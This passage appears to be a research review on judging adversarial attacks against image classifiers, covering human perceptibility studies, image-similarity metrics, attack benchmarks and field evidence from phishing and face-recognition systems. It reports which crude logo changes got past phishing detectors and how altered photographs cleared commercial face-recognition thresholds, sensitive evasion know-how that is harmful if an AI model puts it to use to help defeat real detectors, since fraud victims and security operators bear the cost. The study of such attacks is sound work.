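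The margin has a weak basis. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants and found that the average rating of unaltered photographs varied by up to about 0.2 points. This shows how much the average can change by chance, but it doesn't show how large a gap would matter in practice. The choice of margin makes no difference here because even the smallest gap is five times the margin, but it could matter for a better attack. Using averages could also matter for such an attack. If viewers gave half of its images +2 and the other half −0.2, the average would be 0.9, about the same as for real photographs, although half the images would look suspicious.

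Unaltered photographs received an average rating of only 0.87 over the six experiments, so people often doubted real pictures. In the experiments on AdvPP and ACA, participants doubted them more and took over eight seconds per image instead of about six. The altered images evidently affect how people rate the real ones, so an attack's average rating needs to be read alongside the average for unaltered photographs from the same experiment.

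Fazlija and colleagues tested the attacks on a difficult target, a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, using photographs that it classified with high confidence. Attacks may need more visible changes to fool such a model than an ordinary one. The colour changes were more pronounced than in the example images from the cAdv and NCF papers, though those papers may have shown their best results. The study therefore doesn't show that the same attacks would be as visible against an undefended model.

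In the paper's results, the attacks with higher success rates against the model tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This suggests that success is related to how natural the images look, although the paper concludes that it is not. Six attacks are too few to be confident about this.

### GPT-4o as a stand-in for viewers

A full study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They gave it similar instructions and had it rate 2,966 unaltered and 6,924 altered photographs, one at a time. Rating 2,966 images costs about $4.90.

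GPT-4o rated 95.8 per cent of the unaltered photographs positively. For four of the attacks, it rated between 89 and 95 per cent of the altered images negatively. It did the same for 61.4 per cent of the ACA images and only 29.5 per cent of the images from AdvPP, the attack with the smallest gap among human viewers. The AdvPP images received an average rating of −0.52 from people and +0.50 from GPT-4o.

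GPT-4o could therefore save money by rejecting attacks with obvious changes, but its approval of an image would be poor evidence that people see nothing wrong. Its average ratings ranked the six attacks in roughly the same order as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so comparing only the rankings would hide its failure on AdvPP. Newer models may do better, but their ratings would also need to be checked against people's, especially on the least visible attacks.

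### Why one correlation is 0.94 and another is below 0.3

Fazlija and colleagues also compared people's ratings with fifteen measures that score an altered image against its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, tended to agree best with the ratings. Its rank correlation with them was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. SSIM had the lowest correlation of the fifteen for SemAdv, at 0.07. The 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS measures something different, so it does not necessarily contradict these low correlations.

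| Study | Viewers' task | Each data point | Range of attacks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Same or different, one second each | Average for an attack at one strength (21 points) | Seven attacks, three strengths | 0.94 for AlexNet LPIPS |
| Fezza and colleagues | Rate the damage beside the original | One image (360 points) | Six attacks, five strengths | 0.94 for SSIM, 0.97 for MAD |
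| Liu and colleagues | Rate the damage, or magnify the difference | One image (10,586 points) | Twelve attacks, many strengths | Below 0.89 for PSNR |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Does this image look modified? | One image, with each attack analysed separately | Six attacks, one setting each | −0.06 to 0.46 for TOPIQ |

Averaging can create a strong correlation where single images show none. Suppose an attack runs at three strengths on three images each:

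| Strength | Distances of the three images | Viewers who notice | Average distance | Average who notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5%, 20%, 5% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Medium | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 35%, 50%, 35% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Strong | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 65%, 80%, 65% | 0.8 | 70% |

The three pairs of averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Among images altered at the same strength, the correlation is 0, so the distance doesn't help predict which image more people will notice. The correlation over all nine individual images is still 0.91, because the differences between strengths are much larger than the differences within them.

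The same pattern would produce a high correlation for Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared averages, and for Fezza and colleagues, who pooled single images over a wide range of strengths, but a low one for Fazlija and colleagues, who analysed each attack separately at one setting. Fezza and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 without averaging, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Averaging also doesn't bring the later results up to 0.94. Ranking the six attacks in *SCOOTER* by average TOPIQ score and by average human rating gives a correlation of only about 0.37.

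The viewers' task probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. TOPIQ, SSIM and LPIPS all compare an image with its original, but participants in the 2025 study never saw the two side by side. For example, ACA redraws the entire picture, so the result only vaguely resembles the original, and its average TOPIQ score was the lowest of the six attacks. Yet people rated its images as more natural than those of three other attacks. The low TOPIQ score correctly reflected the weak similarity to the original but did not predict how natural the images looked to viewers.

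Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations. An altered image received about three ratings on average in the 2025 study, compared with 18 in the study by Fezza and colleagues. If differences between images explained a fifth of the variation in single ratings, and the rest came from differences between raters or from chance, even a perfect measure could reach a correlation of only about 0.58 with the average of two ratings, or 0.85 with the average of ten. Noise can't explain the result for AdvPP, because its images received about ten ratings each and the best correlation was still only 0.10.

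No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain uncertain. Showing the same altered images to two groups, one with the originals and one without, would isolate the effect of the task.

Until then, the correlation of 0.94 supports using LPIPS to choose strengths at which attacks of the kinds tested are about equally noticeable on average. It rests on 21 points, and if they were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.86 to 0.98. The true uncertainty is larger because the points include three strengths of each attack. The correlation gives little support for calling a single image imperceptible because of its LPIPS distance, and none for predicting whether a recoloured or redrawn picture will look natural when viewed on its own.

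Measures that compare whole sets of images did even worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight scores, most of which compare the altered images as a group with the real ones, and NCF came first although viewers rated its images the least natural. They take this as evidence that such measures don't match human perception. The number of images may also have contributed, because the Fréchet distance, one of the eight scores, tends to be too high for small samples. It was lowest for NCF, which produced about 2,700 successful images, and highest for AdvPP, which produced about 240.

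### Other viewers and other screens

The participants in these studies paid more attention than most people do to the photographs they see online. Sen and colleagues dropped 26 of their 68 participants for missing obvious changes. Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and half of the images they showed participants were altered. People browsing online get no such warning and expect few fakes, so they might not notice altered images that participants detected. The 2025 study also excluded colour-blind people, who might miss some of the recolouring.

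The screen and viewing distance also affect how visible the changes are. Fezza and colleagues seated viewers at a distance of seven times the picture's height, while Liu and colleagues used a larger picture and a distance of about four times its height. Both arrangements put about 36 image pixels in each degree of the viewer's vision. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held 30 centimetres away and showing the image at full resolution, the figure would be about 95, and fine noise would be harder to see, though zooming in would help. The online studies had little control over these conditions, although Fazlija and colleagues admitted only desktop and laptop users.

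The experiments also provide little evidence about how well a skilled person searching for tampering could detect it. Participants in the 2025 study knew that some images were altered, but they typically spent six seconds on each and had no original or forensic software. The difference maps used by Liu and colleagues suggest how much an investigator with the original could find. None of their 10,586 altered images averaged the top score of 100, which required observers to see nothing even at 20 times magnification.

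## Comparisons of many attacks at once

Most papers that introduce an attack compare it with older ones by giving them all the same perturbation budget and counting how often each succeeds. This avoids weighing success against damage to the image, but the ranking of the attacks can depend on the budget.

### Why one budget can mislead

Suppose we run two attacks on a classifier using the same 100 images, all of which it classifies correctly before the attacks. Attack A quickly finds small changes that work on easy images but fails on hard ones. Attack B rarely succeeds at small budgets but eventually fools the classifier on every image.

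| L-infinity budget | Attack A succeeds on | Attack B succeeds on |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40 | 10 |
| 4/255 | 60 | 40 |
| 6/255 | 70 | 80 |
| 8/255 | 75 | 100 |
| 12/255 | 75 | 100 |

A study at 4/255 would correctly report that A is better by 20 points, and a study at 8/255 would correctly report that B is better by 25. On a graph of success against budget, the two curves cross at a little over 5/255.

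In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10 to compare the Basic Iterative Method, a close relative of PGD, with a version that adds momentum. The momentum version succeeded more often up to a certain L2 distance and less often beyond it. Both attacks were already close to 100 per cent success when the ranking reversed, so the gap after that point can't have been large.

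Wu and colleagues also looked at how 24 papers had compared attacks. All 24 used one or a few points. Twelve also plotted curves, but none summarised them with a number.

### Curves, areas and smallest distortions

A full curve gives the most information, but twenty curves for each of several models are hard to read. A common summary is the area under the curve, which is equivalent to the average success rate over a range of budgets. If straight lines join the points in the table, starting from zero success at zero budget, A averages 52 per cent and B 45 per cent up to 8/255. Up to 12/255, A averages 60 per cent and B 63 per cent. Using the area avoids choosing a single budget, but the order of A and B still depends on the range, which Wu and colleagues say a study should state.

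Their own method divides the range into equal parts and keeps each attack's best result in each part across all parameter settings tried. They assume an attacker who has practised on a copy of the system and knows which settings work at each distance. This is reasonable for estimating what an attack can do, but an attack tested with fifty settings has more chances of a good result than one tested with five, so a fair comparison also requires tuning every attack with equal effort.

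Other studies look for the smallest distortion that succeeds on each image. This gives one distance per image, and the success rate at any budget is the share of images whose distance is no larger than that budget, so one set of distances gives the whole curve of success rate against budget. Each distance is only an upper limit on the true minimum, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

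Researchers often reduce these distances to a median, the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images. In the example, the median is 3/255 for A and 4.5/255 for B. The median doesn't measure performance on the harder half of the images, so A's would be the same if it had failed on all of them. A mean can't include failed attacks, because they have no distance to average. Over successful attacks only, the mean is about 2.5/255 for A and 4.4/255 for B. Excluding the 25 images on which A failed makes its mean look better, because those were the hardest for A.

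A comparison can also keep success and distortion separate, and exclude an attack only if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The remaining attacks form the Pareto frontier. If three attacks have success rates of 60, 70 and 80 per cent and distortions of 3, 6 and 5, the second is not on the frontier because the third has both higher success and lower distortion. Which of the other two is better depends on how much distortion an attacker can accept.

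### How close an attack comes to the best known result

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. It tested five models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and four on 5,000 ImageNet images. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, it searched for the smallest budget that worked.

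Their main score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any attack in the benchmark achieved on each image. The paper defines it with areas under curves, but it can also be written image by image:

optimality = Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ*)

The sums cover the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. dᵢ is the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds on image i, dᵢ* is the smallest distance at which any attack succeeds on it, and ε₀ is the largest of the dᵢ*. If an attack fails or needs a distance greater than ε₀, its dᵢ counts as ε₀. The score is 1 for an attack that matches the best known distance on every image, and 0 for one that never succeeds below ε₀.

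Suppose the best known distances on four images are 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255), and the attack under test needs 1, 4, 8 and 8. Its optimality is (7 + 4 + 0 + 0) / (7 + 6 + 4 + 0), or 65 per cent. If every attack needed 20 on the last image, its optimality would be 89 per cent, with the other three images unchanged. Cinà and colleagues intend the score to be more lenient on robust models, but this also lets one very hard image raise it.

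Success rates alone would have hidden most of the differences in this comparison. The table gives averages for L-infinity attacks over the five CIFAR-10 models. APGDt is a refined form of PGD that tries several target labels, and PDPGD is a later method.

| Attack | Success with no limit on distance | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| APGDt | 100% | 97.6% |
| PDPGD | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |
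| DeepFool, in the Foolbox library | 98.3% | 46.8% |

DeepFool succeeded slightly more often than FGSM but generally needed larger changes. The ranking of attacks also depends on the norm. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD ranked first for L1 with an optimality of 93.2 per cent, but scored only 39.3 per cent for L0. No attack reached 100 per cent under any norm, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found, which supports testing a model with several attacks.

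Two implementations of the same attack can perform as differently as two separate attacks. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had an optimality of 90.9 per cent, but the version in the ART library had about 26 per cent. ART's version uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code did much worse than the AdvLib version (39.1 against 97 per cent for L-infinity), and the two use different loss functions by default. A new attack could therefore seem to beat APGD easily if its designers compared it with the weaker implementation.

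An attack's optimality score is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, so adding a stronger attack can lower it. The score also uses only norm distances, so it doesn't measure how visible the perturbation is.

### The comparison of 23 transfer attacks

Visibility matters more for transfer attacks, because they usually need larger changes than attacks with full access to the target model. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 transfer attacks against 9 defences on 5,000 ImageNet images that four standard networks all classified correctly. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, twice the one at which viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study often noticed changes.

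The study measured visibility in five ways besides the norm: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, a colour-difference formula called ΔE, and the Fréchet distance (FID), which compares the altered images as a group with the originals. Almost all of the 23 attacks were more visible than plain PGD on these measures, despite the identical budget. One exception was RFA, which makes smooth changes and had a better SSIM than PGD. In general, the attacks that transferred best were the most visible. Attacks that use a trained network to generate the changes were the extreme cases, with especially high Fréchet distances.

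No attack did best against every defence. The success rate of one attack, CDA, ranged from 3.9 to 100 per cent across the nine defences. An average over defences would therefore depend heavily on which ones a study included.

Zhao and colleagues also found that unequal settings distorted earlier rankings. Several attacks transform the image, for example by resizing it, before calculating each gradient. Papers on newer versions sometimes used several transformed copies per step for the new attack but only one for older attacks. When every attack used the same number of copies, the oldest of the five, DI, transferred best, and Admix, one of the newer ones, did poorly. The number of steps also affected results, as three attacks that use momentum reached their best success within about ten steps and could get worse with more.

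These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results each time, and the standard deviations for the other seven were at most 1.3 percentage points. None of the original papers on the 23 attacks included a statistical analysis.

They also tested whether the attack behind an altered image could be identified, an aspect of stealth that similarity scores don't measure. A network trained on altered images picked the right attack out of 24 (the 23 plus PGD) for about 60 per cent of new images, compared with 4 per cent for random guessing. An attack's changes might therefore be hard to see but easy for an investigator to trace. A later version of the study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, raised the number of defences to 11, including Google's commercial image-recognition service,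 and added a user study of image quality. It again found that attacks with the same norm limit differed greatly in visibility.

### Equal budgets or equal success

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, dispute the conclusion that transferable attacks have to be more visible. They argue that PGD's images look cleaner at 16/255 only because the attack is weak, with a success rate of about 32 per cent. A stronger attack can reach the same rate with a much smaller perturbation budget.

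Dai and colleagues ran attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 on 1,000 images and plotted success against visibility. At PGD's success rate, the stronger attacks were less visible than PGD on the measures shown. Zhao and colleagues compared image quality with every attack at the same budget, whereas these curves show which attack does the least visible damage for a given success rate, which would matter more to an attacker who can choose the budget. But Dai and colleagues plotted the curves for only a handful of attacks, none of which used a trained generator, so the result may not hold for all 23.

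Their success rates are also averages over eight models, including the one used to build the examples. If PGD always fooled that model, its overall average of 32 per cent would mean an average of about 22 per cent on the seven unseen models.

Dai and colleagues report nine image-quality measures because they consider no single one adequate. Six compare the altered image with the original, two (including NIQE) score the altered image alone, and FID compares whole sets of images. The table shows three of the nine for seven existing attacks at 16/255. Lower values are better for all three.

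| Attack | Average success | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

OPS has the best image quality of the seven attacks by NIQE, the fifth best by LPIPS and the worst by FID. The Pareto frontier of success and image quality also changes with the metric. OPS is the only attack on the frontier under NIQE, because it beats every other attack on both success and quality. The frontier consists of PGD, MDCSMEF and OPS under LPIPS. It includes all seven attacks under FID, because every increase in success comes with a worse FID score.

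That perfect match between FID and success should make us cautious about using FID to measure how visible a change is. FID compares images by their activations inside an Inception network, and an Inception model was also one of the attack's targets. A change that transfers well to classifiers probably disturbs those activations whether or not people can see it.

Dai and colleagues also propose ST, an addition to existing attacks that discourages them from changing many pixels by the maximum amount allowed. With a budget of 16/255, ST improved the scores in 62 of the 63 combinations of seven attacks and nine measures. The exception was FID for PGD. In most cases, the attack used the full budget both with and without ST, so the L-infinity distance was the same and could not have shown the improvement. The 62 results are not independent, though, because many of the measures respond to the same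 reduction in noise. Dai and colleagues also chose ST's strength separately for each attack, and they acknowledge that the scores can't replace a study with human viewers.

Success and visibility may be related across attacks without being related across the images that one attack produces. For most of the attacks they tested, Fazlija and colleagues found almost no correlation between how unmodified an image looked to people and how many models it fooled.

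### When similar scores hide different behaviour

In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) tried to find groups of attacks that have similar distortion scores and behave alike, which would let researchers test a defence with one attack from each group. They ran 12 attacks, with 222 settings in total, on 100 CIFAR-10 images against two classifiers. For each altered image, they calculated four norm distances and eight image-quality scores, and recorded whether it fooled the classifier and whether either of two detectors flagged it.

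Only a few attacks formed consistent groups. The clearest pair was Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which search for adversarial examples in a similar way. FGSM and its multi-step version formed a weaker pair. DeepFool and ZOO had similar distortion scores on one classifier, but the analyses of success and detection did not support grouping them. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that leaving an attack out of a test is risky, even if its distortion scores resemble those of the attacks that remain.

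Attacks with similar success rates can have very different detection rates. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 99 per cent of images and the elastic net attack on 100 per cent, but the detector MagNet caught 72.5 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner images and only 10 per cent of the elastic net images.

The study gives good reason for caution but doesn't rule out useful groups. Eight of the 12 attacks had success rates of at least 96 per cent, which leaves little variation in success. The attacks also ran at very different strengths. FGSM's step setting went up to 0.01 and PGD's up to 10, which may explain much of the difference in how often MagNet caught them (5.7 against 99 per cent). A test with matched strengths and more images could find clearer groups.

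*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on medical images, combining four datasets, seven models, seven attacks and five budgets into 3,500 configurations. SSIM, PSNR and L2 distance agreed closely with one another, with absolute correlations of at least 0.87. Attack success had almost no correlation with any of them (−0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with L2).

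Curl and colleagues take this as evidence that success and distortion are separate aspects of an attack, but the experiment's design could also explain it. They used models trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images, so the models may have misclassified most scans before any attack. One of the datasets has nine labels, and random guessing would be wrong 89 per cent of the time. If the success rate includes these errors, it will be high at every budget.

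The results fit this explanation. When the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, success on unseen convolutional networks rose only from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent. A success rate that barely changes with the budget can't correlate strongly with distortion, which grows with the budget. The study still shows that success rates leave out the size of the budget, since two configurations with nearly equal rates could have budgets that differ sixteenfold. But it is only weak evidence that distortion and success are unrelated for models that work properly.

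### Choosing the measures in advance

A single measure makes it easy to rank attacks but can hide a serious weakness. Several measures can reveal it, but they also give researchers more chances to find one that favours their own attack. Suppose a new attack and an old one are equally good, and chance decides which scores better on each measure. The new attack would come out ahead half of the time on a single measure, but 99.8 per cent of the time on at least one of nine independent measures (1 − 1/2⁹). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a paper that reports only its best measure would still mislead.

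Dai and colleagues tested three versions of ST, and their results show how much the choice of image metric can matter. The version they adopted had an LPIPS of 0.198 and a NIQE of 10.36. Another had a worse LPIPS of 0.241 but a much better NIQE of 7.68. Their success rates were within two points of each other. Someone who cared only about NIQE would have picked the other version. Dai and colleagues published all the scores, so readers can see the trade-off.

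A benchmark can report many scores without showing which attack is better. Cinà and colleagues note that DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, calculated 12 measures for 16 attacks but had no way to rank the attacks. Combining the measures into one score would give a ranking, but researchers would have to choose the weights, and different weights could change the order.

A better approach is to choose one main measure before running the attacks and report the others in full as secondary results. The main measure should suit the situation, including whether the person who might catch the attack has the original image. The plan should also state the range of budgets or the success rate at which the study will compare visibility, along with the images, models, software and amount of tuning for each attack. Otherwise, researchers could still choose a favourable budget after running the attacks.

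Shared benchmarks make comparisons fairer by testing every attack under the same conditions. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, proposes a standard framework after finding signs that some earlier comparisons were unfair. But once designers know which score a benchmark uses, they can build attacks to do well on it, as DASH did with SSIM. A benchmark therefore also needs a measure that none of the attacks was optimised for, preferably a test with human viewers.

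## Evidence from deployed systems on what an attack costs

Researchers who compare attacks usually count a smaller change to the image as better. A smaller change helps an attacker only if visible changes are a disadvantage, and for many people who try to fool real systems the disadvantage is very small.

### Attackers with no original to match

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five constraints on what an attacker can submit and look for a realistic example of each.

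| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that no person can tell | None found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit something that looks real | Entering a restricted area in disguise while guards watch |
| Deliver a message or a working program | Spam, malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

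Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping, or even a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer who sends an advertisement as a picture usually draws it from scratch, so DSSIM can't be calculated because there is no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another image.

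They also ask whether an attacker would use machine learning at all. Knocking over a stop sign requires no expertise and works in any light, whereas a subtly altered sign takes expertise to make and may not fool a real car.

A small experiment tested the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Drawing a straight line at a random angle across a digit made the model misclassify it after a median of 6 queries. The line is obvious, but people can still read the digit.

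Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, and failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists. Their argument also concerns only security. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that small perturbations remain useful for basic research on neural networks.

Some current attempts to avoid recognition are deliberately conspicuous. Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, reports on European designers who use prints, infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories to confuse AI cameras. The wearer has no reason to keep the camera's image similar to an original. The existence of such clothes doesn't show that they work.

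### Where similarity does matter

Visible changes are a problem when a person checks the input or when the user wants to keep the picture. People who protect their photographs with Fawkes still want to post them, so damage to the image is a direct loss to them.

*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) describes a case in which an employee wants to let an outsider through a face-recognition gate at work. The employee submits an altered photograph to the administrator, who looks at it and adds it to the employee's file. The gate then accepts the outsider and still recognises the employee. Obvious patterns on the face could make the administrator reject the photograph, so the attack's objective includes structural similarity.

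The attacker needs more than similarity to the original here, because the original is a photograph of the outsider. Even with an excellent DSSIM, the altered version will still look like the outsider, and an administrator who knows the employee may notice that it shows the wrong person. The attack is more plausible in a large company where the administrator checks only whether the picture looks like a normal portrait.

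### What phishing pages show

Phishing gives the best field evidence, because criminals have a financial reason to evade detectors. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites.

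In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The slides by Apruzzese and colleagues report that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

This sample could easily have missed the most successful attacks. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe one such commercial detector, which compares a page with the websites of known brands and flags it as phishing if the match has high confidence. It treats low-confidence pages as benign and queues those in between for human analysts. A very effective attack would push confidence below the lower threshold, so the page would never reach the queue. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge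 they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

A phishing page also has to convince visitors that it belongs to the brand. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from the middle group to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. Participants easily recognised some of the pages in the study as phishing, but others deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. A page can differ from the real one in many pixels and still be convincing.

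*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest newer study. Ji and colleagues tested published research detectors, not commercial ones, on up to 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that match logos, between 35 and 76 per cent of the missed pages had visible differences, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text. Not all of these were deliberate disguises. For the detector Phishpedia, 19.4 per cent of the misses involved outdated logos, which may only show that its list of logos was incomplete.

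The other missed pages had logos that looked like the brand's own. Ji and colleagues calculated SSIM for 934 of these cases and found that 868 scored below 0.7. The 2018 face attack required an SSIM of at least 0.994, so nearly all of these logos would have fallen far short. The scores are rough because they had to choose which genuine logo to compare each one with, and differences in size or cropping also lower SSIM.

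They also made their own altered pages for 110 brands and gave them misspelled web addresses. The table shows how many Phishpedia detected.

| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| PGD perturbation | 58.3% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
| New colours | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% |

The crude changes worked much better than PGD here, although a stronger perturbation might have narrowed the gap. Removing the logo worked best, but it may make victims suspicious, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

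Evidence from other fields is thinner. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that real attacks on network-intrusion detectors use gradients, but it cites earlier work for this rather than new observations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed widely cited "real-world" cases and found that many were academics testing a system without any malicious purpose. Such tests can show that an attack is possible, but they aren't evidence of what criminals choose to do.

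### Tests on commercial face recognition

Tests on commercial services show whether an attack works against a model whose details are secret. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) took pairs of photographs of different people and altered one photograph in each pair. An attack succeeded if the service matched the two as the same person. They built the changes entirely on substitute models, so the attacker needed no queries and had only one attempt per pair.

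In Zhong and Deng's main example, services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++ all accepted the altered pair. All four services also did much worse on altered photographs from LFW, a standard set of faces, than on the originals.

Huang et al. also used substitute models to build their attack, which they tested on services from Tencent, Aliyun and Face++. The employee's altered photograph has to be similar enough to those already in the employee's file to be added, and it then has to match the outsider. In the Aliyun example, it scored 72, 73 and 69 per cent similarity with three photographs in the file, and Aliyun recommends a minimum of 69 for adding a new one. Another photograph of the outsider then scored 70 per cent against the altered one, just above the default match threshold of 67.87. Before the attack, the outsider had scored below 15 per cent against every photograph in the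 file.

The attack raised similarity greatly but only narrowly cleared both thresholds. A company with a 75 per cent threshold would have blocked both steps, though it would also have rejected more genuine employees. A success rate at the default threshold therefore doesn't show how often the attack would work against a particular customer, whose threshold may be different and secret.

The provider can also replace its model at any time, so a result from 2020 may not apply to its service in 2026. Zhong and Deng published their altered photographs, which providers could have used to improve their models. Testing only the recognition service leaves out other safeguards, such as a check that a live person is in front of the camera. Publishing the similarity scores and the test date would at least let readers apply other thresholds and see how old the result is.

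### Queries, time, access and the risk of being noticed

The "evasion cost" that Hao and colleagues reported for DIVA counts only lost attack successes. An attacker on a deployed system may also have to pay for queries, spend hours on the work, obtain a suitable model and avoid monitoring.

The number of queries an attack needs varies widely. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) fooled research phishing detectors with 30 queries by changing a page's HTML without changing its appearance. A screenshot of the page would have a DSSIM of 0, so image similarity would measure none of the attacker's effort. By contrast, Reza and colleagues had to allow up to 25,000 more queries per photograph to gain 26.5 points of untargeted top-1 success at the tighter L2 limit.

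*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks. Images far from the boundary between two labels took more queries to attack, and newer networks such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to fool with query attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Attacks that combined the target's confidence scores with a substitute model needed fewer queries and smaller changes to the image. An average query count therefore depends on the images, the target model and whether the attacker already has a substitute.

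An attack that uses fewer queries doesn't always take less time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an automated attack. A criminal whose page is likely to be blocklisted within hours might prefer the faster method.

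Researchers rarely measure this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

Computing time matters less when an attack takes only about 20 seconds, as DIVA did. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), testing more candidate changes at each step took more computing but improved the attack only up to a point.

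Query-based attacks require a system that responds to the attacker's queries. Network-intrusion detectors aren't designed to accept queries from outsiders. Facebook's spam filter doesn't respond immediately, and only some of its four layers depend on deep learning. A spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it or whether a model was involved. Transfer attacks don't need responses from the target, but the attacker needs a substitute model that resembles it closely enough.

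Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, propose judging attacks by whether they survive image compression and escape automatic detection and human inspection. They note that some newer attacks can avoid defences that look for suspicious queries, but firewalls may still flag a sudden rise in traffic. The first layers of Facebook's filter are meant to stop this kind of large-scale probing. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone after a single prohibited upload, so even an attack that needs only 6 queries could fail.

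### When a better DSSIM costs more

Zheng and colleagues explain that an attack with access only to the model's final label starts from an image the model already misclassifies, then uses queries to move that image closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. These queries only improve the image's similarity to the original, which makes the trade-off between similarity and queries easy to see.

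In this example with invented figures, an attacker can stop after 500 queries or continue to 10,000. The service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and answers one per second. A person reviews each finished image and more often rejects those with more visible changes.

| | Stop early | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| DSSIM | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Queries per image | 500 | 10,000 |
| Time per image | 8 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
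| Query fees per image | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Share rejected by the reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Average fees per accepted image | $2.50 | $11.11 |
| Average rejections per accepted image | 4 | 0.11 |

Without a reviewer, continuing costs 20 times as much as stopping early and gains the attacker nothing. Even with the reviewer, stopping early is cheaper if a rejection carries no penalty, because the attacker can try again with another image.

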